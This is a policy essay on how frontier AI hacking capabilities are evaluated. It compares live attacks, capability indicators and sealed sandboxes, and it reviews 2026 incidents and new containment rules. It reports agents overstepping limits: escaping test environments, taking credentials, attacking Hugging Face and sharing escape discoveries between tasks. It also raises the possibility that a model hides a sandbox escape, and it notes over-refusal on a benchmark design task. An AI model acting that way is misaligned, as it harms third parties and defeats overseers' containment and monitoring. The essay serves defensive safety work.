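When a security tester breaks into a system, its owner can fix the flaw before a criminal finds it. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in October, in the AI newsletter *AI #192*, that security testers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, which therefore had not caused major damage. In one of them, testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack workspace through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz warns that this situation will not last. If so, an AI agent could make a consenting company safer by attacking it, whereas solving a capture-the-flag task improves nobody's security.

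Sealed tests can provide part of this benefit, as Astra's discovery of two browser zero-days showed. But testing a copy of the software won't find mistakes in one company's installation, such as an exposed password or a machine that missed an update. Finding these mistakes helps the company but may reveal little about the model, as with the badly protected website in Irregular's test. The company can also look for them by hiring people or using an established AI product, without giving access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

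The owner also has to learn of the break-in, which at least two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed.

### The precedent of penetration testing

Companies have long hired people to attack their networks, and governments have endorsed realistic testing. In a 2014 memo, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) said that an adequate test must gather enough data to identify "all significant vulnerabilities of a system in the operational environment". The office uses such results to help judge whether a system is effective and can survive an attack. In Britain, CPNI's *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems* (2011) set out good practice for assessing the computers that control industrial machinery. Many firms had by then connected these computers to their office networks.

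AI agents already do some of this work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Xbow, a security company, uses them to look for vulnerabilities in its clients' systems with permission. The university study took the same approach.

Penetration testing is a less helpful precedent for AI evaluation than it looks, because the two measure different things. A company hires penetration testers it trusts to learn about its network, whereas an AI evaluator is studying the attacker and doesn't yet know whether it will keep to the rules. A hired tester who goes outside the agreed scope also risks being fired and possibly prosecuted, while an AI agent faces neither risk.

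Even a specialist can lose control of an AI agent. Late in 2025, Xbow forgot to switch on its guardrails during a laboratory test. Its agent got into a system, took credentials, and used them to explore the victim's Slack workspace and cloud accounts. "Letting your model loose on the internet has a blast radius," Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios.

Close supervision is the best answer to this objection. The agents in the university study were closely supervised, and none went out of bounds. That is encouraging, but the study covered only one network and used models from 2025. It is a better reason to run more tests of the same kind than to trust a stronger model with less supervision.

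### Consent does not extend to the open internet

An evaluator can run an authorised live test without giving the agent open internet access, and vice versa, although the two often appear in the same argument. An authorised test only requires the agent to reach the client's systems, so the evaluator can block everything else. An agent with open access can reach anyone, even if its intended target is a simulation, as it was at AISI.

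The arguments about defenders and staff, about fixable flaws and about penetration testing all support attacks on an organisation that has agreed to them. They don't support open internet access, because a client can't consent for other organisations. Only the argument that attackers have the internet supports a connection, and it mostly supports access to tools and information. An agent can read a manual without being able to open accounts, upload files or write to strangers.

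Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Irregular's reported rate is lower, but the rate depends heavily on the test. In AISI's test, which had a hard task and open internet access, agents went out of scope in about 8% of runs.

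Monitoring can limit the damage, but it is difficult in a hacking test because the logs are full of permitted attacks. Irregular says that most existing tools flag these along with the forbidden ones. Irregular's incidents also tended to occur late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

Specialists disagree about how much isolation is enough. In Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, Stella Biderman of the research nonprofit EleutherAI calls for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network. Other experts quoted there ask for several layers of protection, so that a single mistake can't let a model out. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before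 release, was less sure in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that existing best practices would be enough. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may not remain true as models improve.

In August, Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing, but by early November it had not announced a publication date. Without the paper, "controlled internet access" could mean anything from a short list of approved websites to a monitored open connection, which is much harder to defend.

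### What live tests would have to show

The case for live testing depends on whether it yields evidence that no safer test could provide and that could change whether a developer releases a model, who may use it or which safeguards apply to it. Greater realism does not justify a live test that yields no such evidence.

A live test would often fail this standard. If a model has already broken into a well-defended simulated network, its developer has good reason to restrict it, and a successful attack on a real company would change little. If a model fails simple tasks even after serious elicitation, testing it against a real network has little point.

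Live tests are useful when simulated results leave doubt about what a model can do. A model might do well on a cyber range that has no defenders, leaving its developer unsure whether it would do as well against a real security team. Or it might narrowly fail on a tidy simulation but be able to break into a real network because the network is messier. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold refers to well-defended real-world systems, so an authorised attack on an organisation with strong defences could provide direct evidence of whether a model meets it.

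Even then, the developer could skip the live test and assume the worst. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* recommends security measures that go beyond the abilities a test has demonstrated, but says nobody can be certain how far beyond. Excessive restrictions also keep a useful model from the people who defend networks. Advocates of live testing can argue that better measurement would avoid this, which is a good argument if live results do differ from those of sealed tests. To make it convincing, they need cases in which an authorised live test contradicted the result of a good simulation and changed what a developer did.

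AISI now applies a similar standard to internet access, requiring its evaluators to justify a connection before they open one. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

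## The case for stopping at capability indicators

An evaluator who agrees that a test must be able to change a decision can argue on that basis against running working attacks at all. Suppose a developer measures a model's hacking skills, finds them high enough to justify safeguards, and applies the safeguards. If the model then carries out a working attack, this only confirms the developer's decision. A failed attack could reverse the decision, but only if the test was good enough for a failure to be reassuring. The attack may also hurt people who had no say in it. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) quotes an expert who says that what happens inside leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

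This argument counts most heavily against live exploitation. Its strict form also rules out sealed demonstrations, because a seal can fail, as OpenAI's did, and a successful run leaves behind a working exploit that somebody could steal.

### The nearest adherents

No prominent participant in the 2026 dispute appears to defend the strict form for hacking tests, but several authors hold parts of it, and their arguments complement one another.

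*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds for risks that include cyberattacks. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety, because risk estimates are uncertain, and acting before harm occurs. On this view, worrying indicators give a developer enough reason to act. But Raman and colleagues also recommend red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, so they don't object to working attacks as such.

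The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that developers often define thresholds by measurable indicators such as test results. It calls such thresholds "useful markers for further intervention" and gives the ability to help cyberattackers as an example. This supports acting on capability indicators, but not ending evaluations there.

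The best evidence from hacking itself is in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026). Barry, who writes for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already led the group to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. If so, the break-in harmed Hugging Face while teaching people who followed the indicators little about capability. However, Barry wrote after the event, when it is easier to see which signs were accurate.

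### Acting on "cannot rule out"

The clearest precedent comes from biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone build a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To keep a model on the ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was well below this threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic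 anticipated in a footnote that a model might stay in this uncertain state for a substantial period.

The evidence about Opus 4 was indirect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model on some proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes for the dangerous ones. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic also ran trials, graded by biosecurity experts, to measure how much the model improved a novice's performance compared with Google search and older models. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as wanting to "bias towards caution", though he did not claim to know "for sure this model is risky".

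The stronger safeguards included improved classifiers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Under this rule, whoever wants fewer safeguards has the burden of proving that the model isn't dangerous. A developer doesn't need to stage an attack to admit that it lacks this proof.

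The same policy had no comparable rule for hacking. It listed the ability to enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks as something to investigate, but said that the exact threshold and necessary safeguards were still unclear. A developer can make a decision from indicators alone only if it has fixed in advance which result counts and how it will respond. OpenAI's "Critical" level, which it has since applied to Astra, is one attempt to do this for hacking.

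### Biology evaluations already stop at proxies

No responsible evaluator would test a model by letting it help a novice make a real pathogen, so biologists have had to learn what they can from substitutes.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on three proxy tasks: designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, trying to disguise DNA orders so that they pass suppliers' checks for dangerous ones, and writing the program for a laboratory robot that joins DNA. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible path to a hazardous sequence, but the agent never follows the whole path.

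Liu and colleagues compared the agents with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. Every model that produced scorable answers beat the median expert. On the design and robot tasks, the best models scored perfectly. On the disguise task, which has no published method, the best model scored 0.78 out of 1 and the experts averaged 0.22.

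The comparison probably favours the models, because all three tasks involve writing code, whereas a biologist would normally use specialised design software or work by hand for two of them. The researchers did check one result in a laboratory, where robot programs written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, using a commercial kit with standard test material.

They also left the prompt for the disguise task out of their publication. This task comes closest to a working attack, because its score depends on whether the design gets past three screening methods. So even in biology, some evaluators go beyond asking questions, and they manage part of the risk by limiting what they publish.

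A second approach is to have novices carry out a harmless procedure in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. They had to get common bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five had internet access only, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

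A difference of one person proves nothing, and experts had helped participants who got stuck. The study's advice on choosing a procedure is more useful. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first, so the procedure must not use hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should be able to create any. Once a procedure meets those conditions, they ask whether it resembles something a malicious person would do. They also recommend studying how the AI helps people rather than seeking statistical significance in small groups.

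Biologists often stop at proxies because the next step is unacceptable, but hacking evaluations differ in two ways. A hacking agent works entirely on computers, so a computer-based indicator should resemble a real attack more closely than a biology test resembles laboratory work, and stopping at indicators therefore loses less information. However, hackers can also attack an isolated copy of a program, while there is no equally safe copy of a pathogen, so the next step in hacking may require only a well-sealed sandbox.

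### When could a working attack change the decision?

An invented example shows when an attack adds something to an indicator. The figures are made up and describe no real model or test.

Suppose that 30% of new models have some dangerous hacking ability. An indicator flags 95% of the models that have it and 40% of those that don't. The developer applies safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 10%. It can also run a live test on flagged models. A harmless model never succeeds in this test, but a dangerous one might fail because the evaluators elicited its ability badly or the target was unusually hard. For 1,000 models, the results are as follows.

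| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance that a model in the group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 15 | 420 | 3% |
| Flagged | 285 | 280 | 50% |
| Flagged, then failed a live test that 80% of dangerous models pass | 57 | 280 | 17% |
| Flagged, then failed a live test that 95% of dangerous models pass | 14 | 280 | 5% |

The indicator alone settles the decision unless a live test would catch more than about 89% of dangerous models. The developer applies safeguards when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 10%. An unflagged model is below that threshold, and a flagged one, at 50%, is far above it. A successful live test raises the 50% to 100%, but the developer was going to apply safeguards anyway. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, an unsuccessful attempt leaves the chance at 17%, so safeguards are still needed. Such a test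 exposes outsiders to an attack without changing the decision. If the test catches 95%, an unsuccessful attempt lowers the chance to 5%, and the developer can release the model without safeguards.

The value of a live test therefore depends on elicitation. Putting the model on a real network doesn't help if the evaluator gives it a poor scaffold, too little time or too few attempts. GPT-5's uneven results in the university study show how much this matters. Repeating a weak test helps only if the failures have different causes, because a second failure caused by the same bad scaffold adds almost no evidence.

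Nobody knows how often a capability test catches a dangerous model, because measuring that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. An evaluator can only argue that the elicitation was strong. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testers had to remove safety training, give the model the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have, and still fail to get sufficiently useful results. In its account of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

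Strong elicitation also makes a test more hazardous, as OpenAI's experience with large reasoning budgets suggests. A live test needs strong elicitation to rule out dangerous capabilities, but this gives a possibly dangerous model its best chance of causing harm. This is probably the best argument for stopping at indicators.

The example also shows the most a developer should spend on the better test. Suppose safeguards for one model cost one unit and work perfectly. A developer that draws its line at 10% is in effect treating the release of one unprotected dangerous model as ten units of harm. Protecting all 565 flagged models costs 565 units. With the 95% test, the developer protects only the 271 that succeed and accepts about 142 units of expected harm from the 14 dangerous models it wrongly clears, for a total of about 413. The test therefore saves about 152 units, which for each model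 tested is roughly 27% of the cost of protecting one model. If the cost of the test plus the expected damage to outsiders exceeds that saving, the developer should skip it.

### False alarms are costly

Of the 565 flagged models, 280 are harmless. An evaluator who always stops at the indicator leaves safeguards on every one of them.

Biology provides some evidence that capability indicators overstate risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the construction of a virus. Models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet only 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with ordinary internet access. On computer-based tasks, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,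 In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, at roughly 17% compared with 5%.

So few people finished in the laboratory study that it could have missed a moderate benefit from AI, so its result doesn't prove the benchmarks wrong. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. The models dated from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

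The burden of an unnecessary safeguard depends on what it blocks. Anthropic aimed its classifiers at a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. Early tests suggested that the classifiers would require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the costs to the company reasonable.

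Three Claude models each refused more than half of the attempts at ABC-Bench's design task, which uses a standard laboratory technique. Liu and colleagues suggest offering tiered access to that capability rather than blocking it for everyone.

False alarms probably do more harm in hacking, because defenders and attackers want much the same help. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to capable models is already making software harder to secure. If defenders lose a useful model because of a false alarm, some flaws they would have fixed stay open.

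A developer can reduce false alarms without demonstrating a working attack by following up one proxy with a better one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans with and without an AI model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Some plans written with AI received expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, which might have been taken as evidence of a general danger. The full comparison with public tools confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, therefore separate preliminary warning signs from confirmed risks. Stopping at indicators can thus include running controlled trials with expert graders, which are far better indicators than quizzes.

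### When every model sets off the alarm

An indicator helps only while it leaves some models unflagged. If the one in the example flagged 95% of harmless models as well as 95% of dangerous ones, the chance that a model is dangerous would stay at 30% whether or not it was flagged. That is above 10%, so the developer would put safeguards on every model regardless of the result.

Anthropic has come close to this in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models have appeared. Meanwhile, the company was still improving the safeguards it had introduced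 as a precaution in May 2025.

Applying safeguards to every model may be tolerable for a developer with only one level of them, but a second level creates a problem. Under the 2025 policy, a model that moved up to the stronger safeguards also needed a follow-up assessment to confirm that it didn't require the next level, and a saturated indicator can't confirm that. The claim that a successful attack changes nothing is wrong in this case, because success against a hard target could justify stricter limits than the indicator had triggered, such as keeping a model inside the company.

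Evaluators can write harder indicators, and will need to, because agents have quickly outgrown the public hacking benchmarks. But a harder test usually resembles the real task more closely. ABC-Bench's disguise task still separates good models from better ones partly because the agent has to get past actual screening methods. A hacking test hard enough to be informative may require a working exploit against realistic software, which would make the test a sealed demonstration.

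### Developers can dispute an indicator

"We cannot rule it out" is a sufficient reason for a company that has agreed to bear the burden of proof, but it is much less persuasive to a rival that hasn't. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

A developer can dispute an indicator on respectable grounds. The *Singapore Consensus* itself says that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world, and Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Even a developer that accepts the indicator can change its policy, since such commitments are voluntary and, as Perrigo points out, the company judges its own compliance.

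Working attacks would not remove this problem, because a developer can also dismiss them by calling the target weak. It would help more if someone other than the developer set the rule. Raman and colleagues want companies, governments and outside experts to agree on thresholds, and they favour making developers show that a model is safe. If a regulator adopted that approach, a developer that disputed its model's indicators would have to produce better evidence of safety or accept the safeguards. Without such a rule, indicators mainly constrain companies already inclined to be careful.

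### Safeguards need some knowledge of attacks

A developer can learn from an indicator that it needs a safeguard without learning what to block. Anthropic worked out what to block in 2025 by consulting people with long experience in biosecurity. They advised that AI would contribute most to the danger by helping with long processes over repeated conversations. Anthropic therefore designed its classifiers to interrupt extended help rather than to hide every isolated fact, such as a chemical formula that anyone can look up.

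Anthropic then tested the safeguards by offering outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past all of a model's protections. One researcher found such a method and received $25,000, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. These tests did not require anyone to carry out the attack that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

The Los Alamos study suggests that harmless stand-ins can supply some of the same knowledge. By watching novices work, Romero-Severson and colleagues identified several points where controls might limit malicious use while still allowing beneficial use. A written test score would not have revealed these points.

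This approach is weaker for AI agents that do the hacking themselves. Human experts know how human attackers behave, but few would have predicted how OpenAI's agents organised themselves. Developers learned that by watching agents work, and it affects how they should build monitoring and containment. They could have learned some of it from a harmless task that allowed agents to cooperate and cheat. But to learn how an agent gets from a first foothold to control of a whole network, they would have to give it a real or simulated network to attack.

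## The case for working attacks in sealed environments only

A simulated network lets a developer watch a complete attack without putting anyone else's computers at risk, as long as the agent stays inside it. Such networks also still distinguish between strong models, which the public benchmarks no longer do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both Astra models had solved the much harder Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network, so the result probably overstates their ability. Even so, the models completed attacks along routes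 that AISI had not planted.

After the summer's incidents, the main evaluators moved towards testing in sealed environments. They let a model complete attacks, but only on copies and simulations, and they put several protections between the model and the outside world so that one mistake can't let it out.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic published the most detailed version on August 31. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows. Anthropic thinks hacking tests need special rules because they favour agents that persist and find ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. It also admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, so when Irregular misconfigured it, there was little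 else to stop the models.

By default, the sandbox has no general internet access and may connect only to the service through which the tester reaches the model. Testers keep the access keys for that service outside the sandbox so that an agent searching the sandbox won't find them.

Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation, since Anthropic had wrongly believed that Irregular's tests were offline. They should also look for weaknesses by having the model study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends a long trial, because a short one could easily miss a weakness that an agent would find once in a thousand runs.

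If the model reports no way out of the sandbox, this is weaker evidence of a secure sandbox than it may seem. The model may have missed a way out in the time it had. It might also have found one and not reported it, which is a good reason to supervise the model closely.

Testers must confirm that each task can be solved. Anthropic says that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to go out of scope. The experience of OpenAI and AISI fits this explanation.

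This practice is hard to follow in the most informative tests. When a range has no planted way in, as with Zero Energy, there is no known route the evaluator can follow to confirm that the range is solvable, so somebody has to break in first. The evaluator then has to rely more on the other protections.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network as instructions. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be connected. An agent told that it has no access may decide that a working connection is part of the simulation, which Anthropic suspects happened in its own incidents.

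Prompt wording may affect a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym tasks with the prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. This tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level under the plainer prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. Because the prompt and the software changed together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the instructions.

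Incomplete instructions may not help much. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt in the July test named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. It left out what they were allowed to do on the internet, where the trouble occurred. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

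Testers must continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. They give the monitor a description of the test's scope to help it tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If the agent leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic previously monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the most part it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a review can uncover a break-in but comes too late to prevent one. In its own tests, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action takes effect.

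### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. It promised that, before restarting them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider the design of its tests and their environments. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

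The bigger change is in AISI's assumptions about models. AISI wrote in its August report that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

OpenAI's August 26 plan for its own research computers assumes that an agent may well take control of some part of them. High-risk work must therefore run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the larger group of machines it belongs to. OpenAI has removed from this environment the package service that its agents exploited, and is isolating, restricting or replacing other supporting services. It is also adding tripwires that alert staff when an agent touches them.

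Under the plan, OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a highest-priority alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Had this rule applied on June 27, the responders would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run, because the alert was genuine and they had traced it to the right place. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and it plans to specify who may pause an experiment and who may approve resuming it.

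| | Anthropic's rules for outside testers | AISI | OpenAI's August plan for its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default | Only if staff can justify it | None for high-risk work, apart from a cached web service for specific needs |
| Exceptions | Case by case, if someone can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope | Case by case, under detailed network controls | Other work may fetch live pages, case by case |
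| Solvable tasks | Tester confirms before the run | Extra checks that the intended route works | No such check, although OpenAI blames impossible tasks in part |
| Response to an alarm | Monitor ends the run and alerts a person | Monitor flags or blocks the action | Staff pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem |

All three organisations therefore make isolation the default and add live monitoring, but all three left room for some internet access. OpenAI has since become stricter, saying in October that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). For tests by outside partners, it had said only that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access.

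The value of the new default will depend on its exceptions. Evaluators are most likely to ask for a connection in elaborate, realistic tests of strong agents, where a connection is also most dangerous. Anthropic's condition is sensible, but someone has to judge whether the monitoring is reliable, and an evaluator who wants the exception has an interest in finding that it is. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tried it on the old record.

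No regulator enforces any of this. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explicitly does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, although the institute hopes shared practices could later inform formal standards.

### What the changes cost

The most visible consequence was delay. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations for about five weeks and had resumed them by the end of August. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review. AISI's highest-risk tests stopped for about two months. Irregular also paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's incident.

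OpenAI's delays affected more of its main business. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of workloads involving Astra. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Sealing tests did not cause all of this delay, because OpenAI was also responding to early signs that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold.

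Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used to run the models being watched, though the share varies widely between kinds of work. A developer can provide this more easily than a small testing company or a public institute.

Pausing evaluations also reduces safety if developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 by early September, while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still suspended. Even with early access, the institute might not have been able to run them before the release.

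The loss of realism is harder to measure. Sealed environments lack an internet connection, and their other protections may also distort results. AISI notes that agents often explore a test environment to learn what they can access, without trying to break out. A monitor that mistakes this for an escape attempt might end the run early, and the evaluator would then record a failure that doesn't reflect the model's skill. Evaluators could limit this problem by publishing the number of runs their monitors stopped, separately from ordinary failures. The remaining results may still not carry over to real networks, but that uncertainty applies to every simulation, however well sealed.

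### Did the incident cost AISI access to Mythos 5.1?

In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was only weeks after AISI had disclosed what Mythos 5 did during its test, but no source here establishes that the disclosure led to the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes both events but reports no link between them and no reason for the decision. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but that does not by itself explain the decision, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

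Later that month, *Politico* reported a different reason for withholding other models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The report concerned models released on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model". If so, the policy might also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, but the official did not mention that model.

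The administration then reversed its request, according to an October *Telegraph* report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

The Mythos 5.1 decision therefore shouldn't be counted as a known consequence of the incident or the new rules. But it did deprive AISI of the period when a developer can most easily act on testers' findings. Anthropic had said in 2025 that government testers' findings led to changes in its defences.

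The incident also exposed how weak AISI's position is. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. That gives it a selfish reason to contain its tests well, because another incident would give a reluctant developer grounds to refuse. Specialists were worried about the risks of outside testing before the summer. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts for a paper that matches kinds of access to a model with the risks they create.

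### OpenAI's environment was meant to be sealed

The obvious objection is that OpenAI already tried sealed testing, and its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models that are best at hacking.

A sealed demonstration tests how well a model breaks into computer systems while relying on a computer system to contain it, so the better the model performs, the less its evaluator can trust the seal. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy although nobody had left them a way in, so a model might also escape a sandbox that nobody deliberately left open.

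OpenAI's later work supports the objection. The company had its strongest models attack the containment it had built for training and evaluation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. It is much better for a company to learn of such weaknesses in an exercise than from a victim, but after a search has found several ways out, it is hard to be confident that none remain.

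The usual reply is that one failed barrier is a reason to build more. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets past a single barrier in one run out of 1,000. Over 10,000 runs, at least one escape is almost certain. Adding a second barrier that fails equally rarely, and for unrelated reasons, cuts the chance of any escape to about 1%. But if the second barrier fails one time in ten when the first does, because the same skill or mistake defeats both, the chance is about 63%.

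The number of barriers matters less than whether they fail for different reasons. Two software barriers may both fail against a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. A missing network cable is a different kind of barrier, because a person would have to plug it in. Full separation is hard to arrange, though, because the sandbox has to communicate with the model. Anthropic's rules allow for that one connection. An outside tester could remove it only if the developer provided a copy of the model to run inside the sealed environment, which would create a serious risk of theft.

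Runs can also fail together. OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's discovery made escape easier for the rest. The calculation above assumes that agents can't share discoveries, so keeping them apart is itself a protection.

Monitoring can still work after the other barriers have failed. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the agents had done. It is also uncertain how long such monitoring will work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer, but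 that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

The objection is right that sealing reduces the danger without removing it, and that a given seal protects less against each stronger model. But it is a weaker argument for the alternatives. With open internet access, an agent can reach a stranger's computer without having to escape. Stopping at capability indicators would not have prevented several of the known incidents. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened during capture-the-flag tasks, which count as indicators. In May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break through the package service because it could not open some files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. Any capable agent with a computer needs containment when it may meet obstacles in its task, whatever the evaluator is measuring.

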